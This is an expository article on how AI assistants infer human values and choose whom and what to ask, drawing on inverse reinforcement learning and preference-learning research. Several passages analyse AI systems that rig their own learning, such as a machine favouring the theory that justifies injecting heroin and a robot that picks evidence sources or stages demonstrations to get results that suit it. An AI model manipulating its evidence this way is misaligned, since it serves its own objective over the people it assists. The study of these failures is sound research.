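The 0.9 is the average of 1 and 0.8, and the 0.6 is the average of 1 and 0.2. Giving the drug is then worth exactly 0, whereas the machine that fully trusted the 80% figure would have valued it at +2.3. If the machine were any more suspicious of the drug, it would abstain.

Data from other people can make the machine more suspicious of a "yes" after an injection. If ten people all say "yes" after an injection, the original human model gives this a chance of about 1 in 3,700, assuming that each person independently has a 40% chance of liking heroin. The machine will quickly favour the theory that heroin makes people say "yes". But this works only because its prior has no compound reward functions. The theory that people are rational and that everyone likes heroin once they have had it predicts ten out of ten just as well. Which of these two theories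 the machine favours then depends on its prior, and choosing that prior takes the same kind of assumption that a designer needs to get around the proof that behaviour alone doesn't determine values.

A bad model of humans can also fit their behaviour very well. Armstrong gave the example of a machine that treats the hypothalamus as the person and the rest of the brain as complicated noise. That model could fit closely, depending on what kinds of noise the machine may consider.

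Simpler mistakes about people can also make an assistant unhelpful. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulated people who were still learning which of several options gave the highest reward, and trained an assistant to help them. With the correct model of how they learned, the assistant improved the results of all four suboptimal learning strategies tested. When it assumed that people already knew the best option and only sometimes slipped, they could do worse than with no help. Dieckow and Murena found that when people can accept or reject a machine's suggestions, merely suggesting the best action for the task can also leave them worse off than no help. Their method therefore estimates when a user will accept a suggestion and what the user will do otherwise.

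Some assistants already work with a limited joint prior. A commenter in the 2016 discussion reported that Dylan Hadfield-Menell was thinking about hypotheses that combine a reward function with a theory of the person's psychology. *Zero-shot assistance in sequential decision problems* does something similar. It gives the assistant beliefs about which biases a person has and lets it plan around what it may learn about them, but the designers still choose which biases it considers.

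### The infant again

The robot that asks the infant is a two-model agent of the kind Taylor described. It predicts that the adult and the infant will disagree half of the time, but it treats whichever answer it hears first as certainly right, which would make sense only if they never disagreed. The heroin machine could exploit a difference between its two models in the chance of hearing "yes", but the robot's two models both give each person an even chance of saying "cook". They differ only on how often the two answers match, which a robot that visits one person never finds out, so its rule passes the test for riggability.

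Christiano would advise giving the robot a single model. Suppose the designer does so, but in that model both people always report the adult's wishes correctly. The robot now has no conflict to exploit. It still goes to the infant, who is nearer and, in the model, just as reliable. It expects to earn 0.6, and the adult gets 0.225, as before.

The single model does help when the robot already knows what the adult wants. If the adult wants the floor washed, the single-model robot expects the infant to say "wash" too, so it washes the floor straight away. This is worth 0.45 to the adult, compared with 0.10 under the first-answer rule. A designer could use this case to tell the two robots apart, since they behave identically in the original house.

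With a joint prior, the robot could also doubt that the infant knows what the adult wants. Suppose it assigns probability r to the infant always knowing, and 1 − r to the infant answering at random. The infant's answer is then right with probability (1 + r)/2, and obeying it is worth more than walking to the adult only if r is above about 0.73. At r = 0.5, the robot would value the infant's advice at about 0.41 and would go to the adult.

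Armstrong's point about compound reward functions also applies here. The designer could give the robot the fixed goal of doing whichever job the first person it asks names. The robot would then be right to ask the infant, and no evidence would change its decision. Some households might want this goal, if the parents had promised to let a child decide. The designer has to give the goal a low prior probability to exclude it in other households, since the robot's updating will be correct either way.

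The robot could try to learn who is reliable by listening to both people for a while. If they agree about half the time, at least one of them is probably guessing. But this rate of agreement is equally likely whether the infant or the adult is the one guessing, so the robot would need some reason other than their answers to trust the adult.

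## What watching people leaves undecided

The robot in the infant's house went wrong by choosing whom to ask. Forbidding questions to prevent this, and letting the robot only watch, is less safe than it looks. The robot can't work out what people want from their behaviour alone, however much it observes, and it still chooses much of what it sees.

### Three people who take an apple

Suppose someone picks a piece of fruit from a bowl of apples and pears every morning, and it is always an apple. Here are three explanations.

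| Person | Value of an apple | Value of a pear | How the person chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational lover of apples | 1 | 0 | Takes the fruit with the highest value |
| Anti-rational hater of apples | −1 | 0 | Takes the fruit with the lowest value |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Takes an apple whatever the values are |

Each explanation predicts an apple every morning. A robot that starts by giving each explanation a probability of one third will still give each one third after a thousand mornings. If the robot does the shopping, buying apples is worth 1, −1 or 0, depending on which explanation is right, so apples and pears both have an expected value of 0.

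Offering a different bowl wouldn't show whether the person is the lover or the hater. If the person also takes pears over oranges, the lover's values for apples, pears and oranges could be 2, 1 and 0, and the hater's could be −2, −1 and 0. Both would choose the same fruit from every bowl.

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this in general. They describe a person as a pair: a reward function and a "planner", the human model that turns the reward function into a policy. A pair is *compatible* with a policy if it produces that policy. For any policy, every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, because it can be combined with a planner like the creature of habit's, which returns the same policy for every reward function. The proof assumes the observer knows the person's policy completely, so more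 data would not change the result. The observer also has no safe choice, because whatever it does, some compatible reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

Standard methods rule out the apple-hater before any data is used. In the Boltzmann formula, the chance of each choice depends only on β multiplied by the reward. Someone with β = 1.1 who values apples at 1 takes the apple three times in four, and so does someone with β = −1.1 who values them at −1. Researchers normally allow only β of zero or more, which is a sensible assumption about people but isn't learned from their choices.

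Looking inside the person may not settle the matter either. Armstrong imagines an agent that keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a button marked X, after which it keeps pressing another. We know the agent's whole algorithm, but we can still read pressing X in several ways. It could be like coercive brain surgery that overrides what the agent wants, like freeing the agent from tiresome social obligations, or like changing which button gives it pleasure. Each reading gives the agent a different reward function.

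### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Scientists often prefer the simplest of several theories that fit the data equally well. Mindermann and Armstrong measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A little extra code turns any compatible pair into the person's policy, and a little more turns that policy into the creature of habit's pair, or into a perfectly rational agent whose only reward is for doing what the policy does. These empty explanations are therefore about as short as any compatible pair, at least in a reasonable programming language. Reversing the signs of both the human model and the reward function also takes very little code, so the apple-hater is about as simple as the apple-lover.

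Mindermann and Armstrong also argue that the pair most of us would accept as correct is much more complex than these, because it would have to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. For example, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, can change what that person will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, both within and between cultures, about which choices are irrational.

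This part is a conjecture, and it has a gap. The correct pair could be very complex and still be the shortest program that generates human behaviour, if people really do work by planning towards goals. But the sign-reversed version of that pair would be about as short, so even then a robot couldn't tell from simplicity alone whether it was helping people or thwarting them.

### Deciding what counts as a mistake

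A machine that only has to match an expert can avoid much of this, because it can copy the expert without knowing what the expert wants. Christiano points out that the difficulty comes when the machine has to do better. Suppose someone always drives home by the coast road, which takes ten minutes longer than the motorway. A better driver would take the motorway if the person's choice is a mistake, but would stay on the coast road if the person likes the view. Both explanations predict the same drive, so predicting it perfectly would only allow the machine to repeat it.

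The model of human error therefore determines which parts of the behaviour the machine should keep. Machine learning usually judges a model by its predictive accuracy, which can't separate the good part of a decision from the bad part. Christiano thinks simple error models work in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. He considers even the "easy" version of goal inference, in which the machine has a person's complete policy and unlimited computing power to find their values, wide open.

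Researchers have made progress by assuming more about the mistakes people make. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer that watches someone still finding out what they like, such as a viewer trying different kinds of film. The observer sees the choices but not how much the viewer enjoyed them. If it assumes only that the viewer's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, it can learn the best option by copying the viewer's latest choice, but it can't learn the full reward function. A viewer who settles on thrillers shows that thrillers are best, but doesn't show whether comedies are almost as good or much worse. For any prediction method, there is some viewer of this kind for whom the errors keep accumulating at a steady rate.

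A Boltzmann-rational learner reveals more because it still sometimes chooses worse options. If the viewer ends up choosing thrillers three times in four and β is 1.1, thrillers are better by 1. If β is 2.2, they are better by only 0.5. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that averaging the choices works in this case, but the observer has to know β already.

Apparent errors can also reflect information that the observer lacks. One test in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulates a traveller who knows a fact about each journey that is hidden from the observer. Two journeys reach almost the same spot and then separate, because the best direction depends on that fact. An observer who records only positions could easily mistake the difference for carelessness.

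Another approach is to learn how behaviour relates to goals from examples in which the goals are known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) did this with simulated robot tasks. The system inferred rewards from gestures that reached towards a goal without picking anything up. It scored 0.82 on a measure of closeness to the goal, compared with 0.90 for an agent trained on the true reward. Methods that imitated the gestures scored zero or below. This approach uses labelled examples where other methods assume rationality, so somebody has to know the right answers for those examples.

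### Means and ends

Even a fully rational person's behaviour mostly shows the means they choose, which could serve different ends. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. An assistant needs to know which, because it should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

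They use a world with three states to show how much damage a small confusion can do. An agent waits an average of 15 turns at a reward of 0, passes through an intermediate state at −1, and reaches a goal worth 20, then has to wait again. A full round takes 17 turns on average and earns 19, or about 1.12 per turn. The agent can also stay in the intermediate state indefinitely, losing 1 per turn.

Now suppose the assistant has seen people head for the intermediate state, and its learned reward function gives that state 1.3 instead of −1. Under this function, a full round earns 21.3, or about 1.25 per turn, while staying in the intermediate state earns 1.3 per turn. The assistant therefore stays there permanently, which is the worst thing it could do for the person. With these numbers, a learned function that is 87% true reward and 13% expected future reward is enough to cause this behavior.

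A common way of learning rewards can produce this confusion. People compare two short clips of behaviour, and the method assumes they prefer the clip with more reward in it. But they may also consider where each clip ends. If both clips start in the same place and last one step, a person will favour the one that leaves better prospects, and the method has to attribute that preference to immediate reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited data of this kind, the method learns the prospects as the reward.

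The theorem about slight confusion covers only the three-state world, but the paper cites similar behaviour in an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. An agent had to use a ladder to reach a key. Its learned reward function rewarded climbing, and the agent stayed at the top rung indefinitely.

A better model of how people choose can separate their goals from their beliefs. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024), simulated people score a clip by the reward in it plus the value they expect from where it ends. Using this model, the learner recovered the same reward function from two people who shared a goal but chose differently because they had different beliefs about the world. It learned faster when both clips in a comparison ended in the same state, because the expected future value then cancels out. Such pairs are rare in ordinary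 life, so someone has to select them.

### Values that never show

Most people would hate to find a scorpion in their bedroom, but few have ever been in a situation that would show it. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) uses this example to introduce the value generalization problem, which is that people care about far more outcomes than their behaviour will ever cover. Statistics can fill some gaps, as when a music service predicts that someone will like an unfamiliar band. They are much less useful for new technologies or unprecedented disasters, and a more capable machine can bring about more such outcomes.

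De Font-Reaulx proposes inferring values from other values. Miriam gets a flu vaccine because she doesn't want flu, so the value of being vaccinated is whatever it is worth in itself plus the difference it makes to her other outcomes. Suppose flu is worth −10 to her, and she believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 5%. The vaccine's effect on flu is then worth

−10 × 0.05 − (−10 × 0.20) = 1.5.

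If she thought she was immune anyway, the vaccination would be worth 0 to her. A machine that has learned that she values her health can use the same reasoning to predict how she would view a scorpion. If it instead treated vaccination as an end in itself, it would have a reason to keep vaccinating her.

The proposal explains how people predict the wishes of strangers, and it gives the machine far more information than a list of preferences would. De Font-Reaulx cites many neuroscience studies as evidence that people value things according to what they expect to result from them, but he doesn't test his method on a machine. He also leaves open what a machine should do when people's values rest on false beliefs. For example, he asks whether it should help someone smoke if they smoke only because they wrongly think it is harmless.

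### A watcher also chooses its evidence

The original calculation didn't depend on words, so it also applies if nobody in the infant's house speaks. Suppose the adult picks up an apron or a mop, depending on which job needs doing, while the infant grabs one or the other at random. The robot adopts the first choice it sees and then stops learning. The infant is still nearer, so the robot expects 0.6 from watching the infant and 0.5 from watching the adult, and goes to the infant.

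The robot could also choose when to watch. If it would rather cook, it could visit the adult just before dinner, or even arrange the scene itself. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the learner chooses the settings in which people demonstrate a task, because seeing someone act under different conditions rules out more reward functions. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) studies a learner whose own behaviour creates the setting. The person's path through a maze depends on the layout the learner has made. Such experiments can help a learner find out what someone wants, but it could also design them to get a result that suits it.

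People can also act differently when they know someone is watching. Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026), in *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, compared a student's open observations in a German intensive care unit with records from Wi-Fi hand-sanitiser dispensers. While the student was there, staff cleaned their hands on 70% of the occasions when they should have. Rahe and colleagues estimate the usual rate at 53%. The true figure may be lower, because the dispensers recorded 3.9 uses per patient per hour with the student present and 2.6 without, which would put the usual rate at about 47%. The extra hand-cleaning stopped as soon as the student left. Who watched seemed to matter too, since a well-known hygiene specialist had consistently recorded rates of 80% to 85% in the same unit. In a São Paulo intensive care unit, *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene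 compliance* found a rate of 40% when no human observer was present, 25 to 30 percentage points lower than with one.

Hiding the observer gives a more typical picture of how staff behave, but it doesn't show what they want. A nurse who skips the sanitiser when alone may not care much about hygiene, or may care but be short of time.

People who know how a machine learns from them may also change their behaviour to influence what it learns. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, gave 750 people a custom music player and varied what they told them about its algorithm. Participants told that it relied mainly on "likes" and "dislikes" used those buttons 1.9 times as much as those told that it relied mainly on listening time. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they adapted their behaviour on the platforms they normally used, and some avoided things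 they liked so as not to get too many more of them. An observer who doesn't account for this will misjudge people's tastes.

The more useful distinction is between evidence the agent can affect and evidence it can't. A robot can't affect a video recorded before the robot was switched on, or a questionnaire the household had already filled in. It can affect whom it follows and whether they notice, just as it can affect whom it questions and how. This influence isn't necessarily harmful. The robot with an uninfluenceable learning process also chose its evidence when it walked past the nearer person to get a useful answer. The influence becomes dangerous when the learning process ignores how the robot obtained the evidence.

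### What a question can add

Asking people what they want can cover situations that their behaviour never will. For example, we can ask Miriam whether she would mind a scorpion without releasing one. Asking can also separate means from ends. If Alice would switch to ice cream that was just as healthy, she was eating vegetables for her health. We can learn this with one question, but watching her would require a carefully matched pair of clips.

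Questions can also fill gaps that demonstrations leave. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot directs a person's attention to features of a task that the first demonstrations left unclear, then collects more demonstrations. The robot assumes that the person wants the same thing throughout but attends to different features before and after the prompt, so it gives the two sets of demonstrations separate reliability parameters. If it pooled them, it would treat features the person overlooked as features the person didn't care about.

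The proof about compatible pairs also applies to asking people what they want, because answering a question is behaviour. Christiano's complete policy includes everything the person would say. If the apple-hater is anti-rational in speech too, they will say "I love apples". To learn from an answer, the robot has to assume something about how answers relate to wishes.

Armstrong's post *Normative assumptions* considers training a machine to discount lies and biases, using a database of statements that people have labelled as misleading. But the labels also come from people, who may be wrong or dishonest when they give them. The post also shows how much judgement goes into calling something a bias. Nearly everyone calls it a mistake when a random number changes what someone will pay for a product, but it seems reasonable for a buyer to offer less after the seller insults them in public, though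 the change in price could be the same. We tell the two cases apart using our ideas about what people care about, which Mindermann and Armstrong call *normative assumptions*.

A modest assumption of this kind can accomplish a lot. Suppose the robot asks the person at the fruit bowl whether they like apples. It assumes that people try to answer truthfully, however they choose fruit, so the lover would say "yes" with probability 0.9, the hater with probability 0.1 and the creature of habit with probability 0.5. After a "yes", the probability of the lover rises from one third to

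0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.5) = 0.6,

and the probability of the hater falls to about 0.07. One answer has done more than a thousand apples, because the robot trusted the person's speech more than their choice of fruit. If the person answers at random, as the infant does, all three probabilities of a "yes" should be 0.5, and the robot should learn nothing.

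## Choosing whom to ask and what to ask

A robot that treats answers as evidence can estimate how much it will learn from a question before asking it. To do this, it needs a probability for each candidate reward function and a human model for each person it could ask. It can then choose whom to ask based on how informative the answer is likely to be, not just on who is nearby.

### What the robot expects to learn

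Most of this research uses the Boltzmann-rational model. For a choice between two options, i and j, the formula simplifies to

P(i over j | R) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(R(i) − R(j)))).

Only the gap between the two rewards matters, and at β = 0, where choices are random, even the gap makes no difference.

*Expected information gain* is the average amount by which an answer should reduce the robot's uncertainty. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits: two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 1 bit, and a certainty has 0. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, have the robot ask whichever question has the highest

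I = H(R) − E[H(R | q)] = H(q) − E[H(q | R)],

where q is the person's answer. The expression in the middle is the robot's present uncertainty about the reward function minus its average uncertainty after the answer. The one on the right has the same value but is easier to interpret. It is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew what the person wanted. A good question is therefore one whose answer the robot can't predict but the person can give easily.

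Suppose the robot in the infant's house is learning what the adult wants, starting from even odds on R-cook and R-wash. It can't predict either person's answer, so H(q) is 1 bit for both. If it knew the adult's wishes, it could predict the adult's answer exactly, so asking the adult gains 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Knowing the adult's wishes wouldn't help it predict the infant, who is a teacher with β = 0, so asking the infant gains 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If the infant says "wash", the probability of R-cook becomes

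(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5,

and it would also be 0.5 if the infant said "cook".

The one-job limit changes what the trip west is worth. Visiting the infant and then cooking is now worth 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35. Going on from the infant to the adult and doing what the adult says takes seven turns and is worth 0.75 − 0.35 = 0.40. Going straight to the adult is still worth 0.50, so the robot does that.

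An older measure called *volume removal* scores a question only by how hard the answer is to predict, ignoring whether the person can answer it. Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing someone the same option twice gets the highest possible score, although the reply gives no information about what the person wants. They think volume removal worked in practice only because the search for the highest-scoring question usually got stuck on a more useful one. Volume removal would also bring back the infant problem. At even odds, the infant's answer is exactly as hard to predict as the adult's, so a robot that used this measure to choose whom to ask would rate them equally and go to the nearer one, even if it knew that the infant was guessing.

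### If the robot misjudges someone's reliability

Now suppose the robot thinks the infant has β = 3. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, it expects the infant to be right with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−3)), or about 0.953. The infant says "wash". The robot's probability for R-cook falls to

(0.5 × 0.047) / (0.5 × 0.047 + 0.5 × 0.953) = 0.047,

when it should have stayed at 0.5.

The mistake also affects whom the robot asks. It expects to earn 0.75 × 0.953 − 0.15 = 0.56 by asking the infant and 0.50 by asking the adult, so it goes west. The adult gets 0.225, the same as under the first-answer rule.

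Asking the infant again makes things worse. If the infant guesses afresh each time, every answer multiplies the robot's odds by about 20 toward one job or the other. After 16 answers, one job is typically ahead by four answers. The robot would then give odds of about 160,000 to 1 in favour of a job picked by chance.

The opposite mistake, underrating the adult, does less harm in this house. If the robot thinks the adult has β = 2, and so is right only 88% of the time, it expects 0.75 × 0.881 − 0.25 = 0.41 from asking and cooks at once. The adult loses 0.05 as a result, compared with a loss of 0.275 from overrating the infant.

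Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found a similar asymmetry in simulated grid worlds. Researchers often set β to 1 by default, which led to much worse inferences when the simulated person's true β was lower. Assuming too low a β did relatively little harm. One reason is that when a person makes a bad choice, the probability of that choice under the true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. A robot that assumes too high a β can therefore rule out the true reward function because of a mistake. Ghosal and colleagues advise erring on the low side.

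Underestimating β can still hurt if the robot also chooses what kind of feedback to request. In one simulation, people's comparisons were far more reliable than their demonstrations, but the robot assumed β = 1 for both. Correcting β when choosing questions mattered a lot because the robot had been undervaluing comparisons.

To estimate β, Ghosal and colleagues give people a known goal and observe how well they pursue it. In a study with seven users, using the estimated β improved learning from demonstrations, which the experimenters had made difficult with slippery controls. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. A fitted β also improved learning from simulated people who were short-sighted, but not from simulated optimists, whose mistakes didn't look like random noise. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes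 changing β to weight each comparison by how faithful it is likely to be, instead of using one fixed value for overall noise, as standard methods do.

### When a less rational teacher tells the robot more

Always asking the person with the highest β is often not the fastest way for the robot to learn, as Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) show in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*. In their model, several teachers share one reward function but differ in β, and the robot knows each teacher's β. At each step the robot draws two items at random. For each teacher, it calculates how far its beliefs would be from the truth, on average, after that teacher compared the items. It then asks the teacher for whom this expected error is lowest.

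Mistakes can be informative because they are more common when two options are close in value. Suppose the robot knows that restaurant A is better than restaurant B, but thinks the gap is equally likely to be 1 or 3. A perfectly rational teacher picks A in both cases, so the robot learns nothing about the gap by asking. A teacher with β = 1 picks B with probability 0.27 if the gap is 1 and 0.05 if it is 3. If this teacher picks B, the robot's probability that the gap is 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.85. The infant would pick B half the time whatever the gap, so the robot learns nothing about the gap from the infant's mistakes.

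Barnett and colleagues tested the method on simulated restaurant recommendations, with 21 teachers whose β values ranged from 0 to 4. Over 100 questions, it learned more accurately than always asking the most rational teacher, picking teachers at random or using only teachers with β = 1. The best β fell as learning went on. Reliable teachers were most useful at first, when the robot had not yet learned which features people liked. Noisier teachers helped later to show how much people liked those features. A robot that only has to choose between two jobs doesn't need this second stage.

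Barnett and colleagues also prove that the robot's beliefs converge on the true reward function if it keeps asking random questions of teachers whose β is positive and finite. But the robot has to know each teacher's β, and their model excludes systematic biases and differences in taste.

### Letting the robot choose its teachers

A follow-up, *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023), drops the assumption that asking is free. Its agent can use each turn either to act or to ask one of several teachers, who may charge different amounts. The agent can't see the reward its actions earn, so it learns how good they are only by asking.

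In Freedman and colleagues' main example, a system recommends conferences whose papers a student should read, and it can ask three professors which kinds of paper are relevant. One professor has β = 50, one has β = 0.01 and one answers completely at random. The only penalty for asking is that the system makes no recommendation that day. They ran 20 versions of the task for 1,000 steps each. Their agent earned more reward than agents that asked questions only during an initial period of 50, 100 or 200 steps. It asked less at the start but kept asking occasionally throughout. It also did much better when it could choose which professor to ask than when one was picked at random.

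This agent can choose its own sources, as could the agent in the infant's house, where that freedom caused trouble. But this agent treats a professor's answer only as evidence about relevance. That makes its learning process uninfluenceable, so it has no incentive to exploit the freedom.

Freedman and colleagues also estimate β from the teachers' answers. If a teacher compares the same two items many times and picks the worse one with frequency P, the estimate is

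β = ln(1/P − 1),

up to a scale that is the same for all teachers. The infant has P = 1/2, which gives ln 1 = 0. Someone who picks the worse item one time in 20 gets ln 19, or about 2.9. So repeating a question can reveal who is guessing, which the robot couldn't tell from how often the adult and infant agreed. But an infant who guessed once and then stuck to that answer could look perfectly reliable. The formula also requires the robot to know which item is worse, since otherwise it can't distinguish a good teacher from one who is consistently wrong.

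Freedman and colleagues also warn that mistaken estimates of β might track seniority, education or cultural background, so that the system would rarely consult some groups. They suggest auditing the estimates and putting fairness constraints on who gets asked.

The parameter β also can't settle a real difference in what people want. Freedman and colleagues assume that all teachers share one utility function, and leave the question of how to combine different values to social choice theory. Their assumption fits an adult and an infant who is guessing at the adult's wishes, but not the child choosing a career. The mother and father may both know exactly what they want and want different things, in which case the designer must still decide whose opinion counts.

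### Asking about what the demonstrations missed

People can give unreliable answers when a question's options are too similar. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a robot that wants to know how fast to reach for a plate and considers every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely. If it chose questions by volume removal, it would ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1, because the answer would split the possibilities in half. But few people could tell those speeds apart, so the answer would be close to a guess. Choosing questions by information gain favours options that differ visibly. In a user study and on a real robot, people found these questions easier, and in simulation the robot learned faster.

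Watching a person can help a robot decide what to ask. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) note that people can't attend to everything while demonstrating a task. Someone who shows a robot arm how to carry coffee may keep the cup well away from a laptop but forget about the person sitting nearby. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the robot dealt with such gaps by requesting more demonstrations. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, it asks the person to compare two movements instead.

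The robot first sorts the task's features into those it learned well from the demonstrations, those it learned badly and those that don't matter, with a language model helping to identify the irrelevant ones. Before asking anything, it keeps what it learned about the first group, discards what it inferred about the second, and assumes that the irrelevant features have weights near zero. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty is then about the badly learned features, so the question with the highest information gain will usually be about them.

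The robot can also tell the person which features to focus on. It then sets β to zero for all the other features, which means it treats the person as guessing randomly about them.

Merker and colleagues simulated a robot arm carrying a utensil near a stove or coffee near a laptop. They compared the new method with standard question selection, which starts from everything the demonstrations seemed to teach. The new method earned 13.0% more reward after five questions and 11.3% more after ten, averaged over 20 combinations of badly taught features. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove scene, when the demonstrations had badly taught two features, the distance from a person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

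In a study with 12 participants, the corrected beliefs and the explanations each improved what the robot learned, and they worked better together. Participants also found the questions easier and less work when the robot explained them, but they didn't significantly prefer those conditions overall. The experimenters told participants what the robot should do and told the robot which feature it had learned badly, so the study shows that people could convey a known goal when the diagnosis was always right.

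In simulations with only one badly taught feature, the results with explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined, because the answers didn't cover how to balance that feature against the others. Some participants felt this limitation too. One was unsure how much priority to give the feature, and another preferred to do the balancing.

This is good evidence for combining watching and asking, but only for tasks with a short list of known features. It also suggests that comparisons can save effort. Participants rated the physical demand at 3.8, while an earlier group that had guided a robot arm by hand rated it at 31.7. The difference in overall workload, 17.4 against 24.2, was not statistically significant.

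A good demonstration is more informative than a comparison, but Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons are more informative when people are very noisy, even if β is the same for both. A noisy demonstrator chooses among all possible movements, many of which reveal little, whereas in a comparison the robot can pick two options that would both be informative. The common practice of starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons is therefore not always best.

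### Deciding whether and when to ask

An answer can be informative without being useful. The robot with probability 0.75 on R-cook had no use for an answer from an owner who was right three times in four. But the expected information gain from asking is 0.14 bits, so a robot that judged questions only by information gain would ask anyway.

Bıyık and colleagues give each question a cost. The robot asks the question with the highest information gain minus cost, and stops when that difference is negative for every question. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) tested the rule with simulated users in four environments and found that it stopped at a nearly optimal point. However, someone still has to decide how many bits of information justify interrupting a person.

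Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, measure a question's benefit by reward instead. Their robot calculates how much each possible answer would improve what it does next, and asks only if the average improvement exceeds a threshold. In a driving simulator, the car might ask whether to slow down or change lanes to overtake another vehicle. With 22 users, the car asked 8.2 questions on average and ended up within 8% of people's preferred speed. A version that asked whenever it was uncertain asked 10.3 questions, mostly repeats of the previous question, and was off by 15%.

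Asking can also lower an agent's total reward. Freedman and colleagues applied their method to a simulated vaccine trial in which the "teachers" were symptom surveys and two kinds of COVID-19 test. An agent that vaccinated people at random and never paid for a test earned slightly more reward on average than the agent that tested selectively. But the random agent never found out which vaccine was best, which was a main aim of the trial.

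The agents that asked only at the start represent the usual practice of learning a reward function first and optimising it afterwards. The results favour mixing learning and optimising, at least in problems small enough for exact updating. Laidlaw and colleagues found the same in their building task, where assistants trained through an assistance game outperformed assistants trained in other ways, both in simulation and with real people. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues propose a measure called *assistance regret*, which accounts for the mistakes an assistant makes while learning. It is the gap between what the human and assistant earn over all their interactions and what the best joint policies would have earned in hindsight.

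### How often language models ask

Language models face the same decision when a user's request leaves something out, and they often guess. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because different actresses played her in films from 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80% of the time. But when they had to answer the questions, even the model that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less.

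Su and Cardie suggest that training is responsible, because human raters reward answers that seem helpful. They didn't test this explanation. The models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so a model that asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous would annoy people.

Newer models vary widely in how often they ask. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave three models incomplete instructions for office tasks and a tool for asking a simulated user questions. Each model ran 100 sessions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

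Asking more doesn't guarantee better questions. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark that removes details from long tasks, found that GPT-5.2 asked for unnecessary clarification in 38% of the trials where it asked anything. Gemini models asked for too little in 31% of theirs. Across all models, 26% of trials had too little clarification, compared with 48% of trials where the task failed. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), Mistral-Small-24B averaged six questions, Qwen3.5-27B four and Gemma-4-26B two. Most questions were about whether a plan fitted the person's goals, and fewer than 20% of Qwen's were purely about what the goals were.

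Gulati and colleagues also measured how much an answer is worth at different points in a task. They turned off the asking tool and inserted the missing information themselves, in a message from the user. They expected its value to shrink as the model committed itself:

value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t)),

where C(t) is the share of actions so far that depended on the missing information. In the infant's house, for example, the adult's answer is worth nothing once the robot has done its one job.

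The effect was strongest when the instructions left the goal unclear. These are the proportions of tasks in one set that a model completed in at least one of three attempts.

| When the model got the missing information | Goal missing | Input data missing |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
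| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Learning the goal early nearly doubled the success rate, but learning it 30% of the way through a task gave only about a quarter of that gain. Information about which data to use lost its value more slowly, perhaps because models could find some of it by exploring. Some of these comparisons rest on few tasks, and the pattern doesn't hold for everything a user might leave out. In code repair, telling the model about a missing constraint 90% of the way through still gave a success rate of 0.68, compared with 0.56 without that information.

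When the models could choose the timing, they asked late. In the office sessions, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked its first at 50%.

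## When a question changes the answer or the person

Methods for choosing questions usually assume that asking does nothing except produce an answer. But different wording can change a person's answer without changing their wishes. People also learn things from a question, and over time, talking to a machine can change what they want. A better model of the person can account for wording and for what they learn. If their wishes change, the designer has to decide which wishes the machine should serve.

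### Better outcomes or better decisions

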